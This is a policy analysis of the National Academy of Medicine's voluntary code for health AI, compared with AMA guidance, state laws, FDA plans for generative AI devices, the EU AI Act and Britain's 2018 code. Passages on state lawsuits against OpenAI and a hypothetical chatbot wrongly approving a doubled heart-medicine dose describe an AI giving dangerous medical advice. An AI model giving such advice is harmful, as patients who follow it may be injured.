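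The National Academy of Medicine offers the regional centres for electronic records as a model. It reports that most of the providers the centres helped adopted electronic records, and that nearly half met the conditions for federal payments. These figures do not show how many would have done so without help. The centres also existed because Congress had ordered and funded them, so a similar programme for AI would depend on a decision the academy cannot make.

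### Signs of uptake

If a health system changed a purchase, a contract or a monitoring schedule because of the code, that would be strong evidence of the code's influence. Nine months after the code was published, Cary and colleagues explained how leaders could put it into practice but did not name a health system that had done so. Their example of a practical model is Duke Health's procedure for overseeing algorithms, but a 2024 paper had described that procedure before the finished code appeared. The alignment announced by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation is weaker evidence, because an organisation can align itself with a code that matches what it already does.

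Medical associations have continued to produce their own guidance. An AMA toolkit shows hospitals how to set up governance, write policies and evaluate vendors, and includes worksheets and sample documents (Fierce Healthcare, *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*). It therefore covers some of the practical detail that Cary and colleagues found missing from the code. The AMA also plans to develop standards for AI tools that support clinical decisions, such as a requirement to show the evidence behind a recommendation (Pierce, 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). In August 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026) published an ethics paper on AI in medical practice.

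The academy hoped that organisations would write their own detailed rules, so the new guidance could mean that its plan is working. But these associations had their own reasons to write about AI, and they might have produced much the same documents without the code.

A task force of the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) wrote that no national policy or governance structure was in place to guide the development and adoption of AI that is not a medical device. Either the task force overlooked the code, or it did not think that a voluntary framework counted as one.

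## A code for one sector compared with rules for all AI

Two kinds of rules could fill the gap that the Minnesota task force described. Sectoral governance means AI rules for one field, such as health care, usually written by or with that field's institutions. Horizontal governance means rules that apply to AI in every field. Either kind can be voluntary or binding.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
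| **Health care only** | The code; the UK health department's 2018 code of conduct | American and European medical device law; HIPAA, the American health privacy law |
| **All fields** | The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | The EU AI Act; the EU's general data protection law |

The code is voluntary and covers only health care, while the EU AI Act is binding and applies across sectors. The effects of these two differences are easy to confuse. A hospital supplier can ignore the code because it is voluntary, and a binding law for health care alone would be enough to prevent that. Making the code compulsory for hospitals would not address consumer chatbots, which fall outside its usual channels because it is limited to one sector.

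The most detailed criticisms of the code are about nurses and hospital committees (Cary and colleagues) and the wording of the draft (Novakowski and colleagues), not the code's scope. Most arguments about scope come from wider debates over health AI, so applying them to the code is an inference. A global review of health AI governance is also unlikely to include the finished code. The review's protocol, *Mapping National Governance of AI for Health* (Wang, George and colleagues, 2026), defines governance as oversight by governments, and the search ended in April 2025, a month before the academy published the code.

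### What health care already has

A code for health care can draw on the sector's regulators, accreditors, professional duties and established ways of measuring results. A hospital that monitors a sepsis alert, for example, already records deaths and complications, employs nurses and doctors who answer to licensing boards, and has staff who investigate errors. A rule for all AI must also cover uses such as film recommendations, so it can't define good performance nearly as specifically.

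In its chapter on putting the code into practice, the National Academy of Medicine suggests that Medicare's existing safety requirements for hospitals could cover some standards for local governance, although some hazards of AI would probably need separate controls.

Hospitals have made a similar argument about binding rules. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to focus on higher-risk AI devices after they go on sale and to fit any new requirements into existing regulation.

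Some evidence from Britain and the EU suggests that general AI bodies are willing to leave health care to its own regulators. In *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, Fenech and Buston (2020) recall thinking in 2018 that the general bodies and the health regulators might clash. No clash occurred, because the new bodies left health care alone. But health care already had so many regulators that these needed to coordinate to avoid leaving gaps. The paper also predates the EU AI Act, which brought medical devices under a general AI law.

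### Patients who ask a chatbot at home

General-purpose models weaken the case for a code for one sector because the same model can summarise a contract, help with homework and answer a question about chest pain. Patients can use it without involving a hospital or a doctor.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that, among other harms, ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

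Suppose a man at home asks a chatbot whether he can double the dose of his heart medicine, and it wrongly tells him that he can. The code's language covers this case well enough, since the answer is unsafe, a developer that put human health first would try to prevent it, and the fifth commitment calls for monitoring of effects on health. But most of the ways the code might influence a developer depend on health care organisations. Here there is no hospital committee to test the chatbot, no purchasing contract to set conditions, no accreditor, and no nurse to notice the mistake. A developer such as OpenAI would have to apply the code voluntarily, and none of the code's authors or working-group members came from OpenAI.

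The code would have much more effect if the man's hospital offered him the same model through its patient website, because the hospital would be expected to test the model, tell patients about it and monitor the results. The code's practical reach therefore depends on who supplies the chatbot, even when the advice and the danger are the same.

Binding health care rules can have the same limit. Fenech and Buston point out that HIPAA's privacy rule does not cover health information that users generate themselves. The FDA's authority over devices covers only products that meet the legal definition of a device, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency to keep other tools out of its plans. The state suits avoid this problem because a company can be accused of misrepresenting its product's safety whether or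 not the product is medical.

Developers may also prefer rules that cover all AI. A company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and schools could face three sets of questions about how it trained and tested the model, and answering them once would be cheaper. But a hospital could not learn from general answers how many cases of sepsis the model misses on its wards. Common rules for the model and health care rules for its medical uses would make sense, although the two sets would have to be consistent.

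### State laws and federal agencies

The National Academy of Medicine does not offer the code as a substitute for law. It worries that a patchwork of state laws will be costly for small companies and that some firms will keep their products out of states with burdensome rules. State laws already differ. California requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025. A company selling a patient-messaging assistant that also offers counselling would have to label some messages in California and switch off the counselling in Illinois.

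As a remedy, the National Academy of Medicine proposes task forces of federal and state legislators and regulators, who would make decisions jointly, align their rules and develop common measures of how well AI regulation works. This would help patients only if the common rules were good, and they could be weak. The suits against OpenAI show that states may act when the federal government has not.

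An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Successful challenges would leave fewer differing state laws in force, but would not replace the lost protections with the common ones the academy wanted.

Although the code is voluntary, much of the work it proposes is for government. The National Academy of Medicine's list of priority actions names federal agencies under all six commitments. Besides their work on certification and measures of bias, these agencies would work with researchers, accreditors and patient safety organisations on measures of quality and safety. Several agencies, including the Health Resources and Services Administration, which supports care for underserved communities, would help organisations with few resources.

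One of these agencies already had a binding rule that supported the code's aims. In 2024 the federal health IT office required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including what each model is for, what data went into it and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. The academy describes this as an initial set of transparency requirements. But in December 2025 the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation programme. Without them, a hospital that wanted to know where a sepsis model's training data came from would have to get that information through its contract with the developer.

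### Examining AI like a doctor

Generative AI is hard to regulate as a conventional device because it can give different answers to the same question and nobody can test every question in advance. The academy cites a 2024 proposal by David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, who co-led the code, to treat clinical applications of generative AI as "a new type of clinical intelligence". Much like clinicians, these applications would be trained, tested, supervised and retrained, and regulators would receive regular reports on their quality.

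The FDA has since considered something similar. It had already asked for advice in September 2025 on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes the possible process:

1. A tool would take the equivalent of a medical board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and the ability to perform well across different populations.
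2. It would then face a test on real cases. For some tools, an analysis of past records might be enough. Others might run in "shadow" mode in a clinic, where staff can compare their answers with actual decisions before the tool affects anyone's care.
3. After its release, the maker might have to keep checking for declining performance and periodically repeat the exam.

Many tools might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician. This gives "effective" a more definite meaning than the code does. But the FDA would still have to decide whether to use generalists or specialists, and whether to test each tool alone or with the doctor using it. It would also have to decide what to expect of vendors that build on another company's model, which they may not be able to inspect or control.

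The FDA's plan also differs from the proposal in the code. Blumenthal and Patel suggested treating these applications as something other than devices, while the FDA would examine them as devices. The resemblance between the plan and the proposal does not show that the code influenced the agency.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changed no requirements. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive noted that consumer tools were spreading while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

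The paper would also do little for the man with the heart medicine. It raises the possibility of stricter controls on functions for patients, who are less able than clinicians to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same reasoning applies to a general chatbot that gives medical advice at home, but the paper is about medical devices.

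### Where the American Medical Association stood

In the autumn of 2026 the AMA wanted both federal regulation and detailed guidance for medicine. Commenting on the FDA's plans, it called for oversight in proportion to risk that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. In mid-October it also published a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). It published a framework on liability two weeks later.

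Other groups representing health care providers were asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies making the devices were best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The AMA shares the academy's worry about conflicting rules. *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the AMA told a Senate committee that fragmented or duplicative regulation could hinder adoption and asked for a whole-of-government approach. However, the AMA limits the comparison between AI and doctors, answering "Not AI" to the title question of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

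Software could still take a board exam, because a tool can pass an exam without receiving a licence. But the analogy is weaker when it comes to penalties, because a doctor who repeatedly harms patients can lose a licence and a livelihood, and a model has neither. Any penalty would have to fall on the developer, the hospital or the doctor who relied on the model.

### Medical AI under the EU AI Act

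The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines general rules with special treatment for products that already have their own safety laws. AI in a medical device is "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most software that helps diagnose or treat patients. A sepsis alert would therefore normally be high-risk.

The maker would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, design the alert so that people can oversee it, and tell hospitals how accurate it is. A hospital would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the alert, and monitor its operation. These duties resemble the code's commitments, but a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

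However, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting the number of sepsis cases that an alert may miss, and it relies on technical standards for much of the detail. Delays to those standards were one reason the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. The binding law thus faced the same lack of standards as the code's Tight-Loose-Tight model. For medical devices, the Commission proposed moving the date from 2 August 2027 to as late as 2 August 2028, so these duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

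The Act has a clearer advantage with general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document new models and give information to companies that build products on them. The law therefore entitles a vendor of hospital software to some information about the underlying model, while a year later the FDA was still asking what to do about such vendors. But a general chatbot does not become a high-risk medical device just because someone asks it about heart medicine. The Act would require it to make clear that it is a machine, though a worried patient might still follow its advice.

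European developers also face overlapping rules, even under a horizontal law. The maker of a sepsis alert has to comply with both device law and the AI Act, although one assessment can cover both. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the Act's high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that AI requirements should be introduced through device law instead. That would move European medical AI partway back towards sectoral governance.

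### Britain's earlier code

The UK health department published a code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology in September 2018, more than six years before the academy's finished code. Like the academy's code, it covered one sector and was based on principles. The department developed it using the Delphi method, questioning experts in several rounds to find where they agreed. The code had reached its third version by the time Fenech and Buston described it. They reported that it had been broadly well received, and they expected it to become a global standard.

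But they called principles "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for safe and ethical health technology. Many developers came from the technology industry and did not know health care's norms. The code set goals for these developers, who wanted to know how to show they had met them. Novakowski and colleagues raised much the same question about the American draft in 2024.

NHSX, the government unit then in charge of technology policy for the National Health Service (NHS), responded in October 2019 with practical guidance. Fenech and Buston had a stake in the guidance because their think tank, Future Advocacy, helped write the part on transparency and the safe integration of algorithms. They advised health care developers to learn from the wider technology ethics community instead of starting again. Some of the tools they recommended came from outside health care, such as the Open Data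 Institute's "Data Ethics Canvas", a worksheet for thinking through how a project collects, uses and shares data. The academy's code could likewise remain a health care code and borrow methods from other fields.

By January 2021 the department had turned the UK code into *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*. The NHS also introduced its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which buyers use to check a product's clinical safety, data protection, security, ability to work with other systems, and ease of use. This gave developers that wanted to sell to the NHS a commercial reason to produce evidence.

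The British government could take this step because it issued the code and ran the country's main health service. NHSX had also taken responsibility for enforcing a ban on exclusive data-sharing deals between hospitals and companies. The National Academy of Medicine has no comparable power over purchasing.
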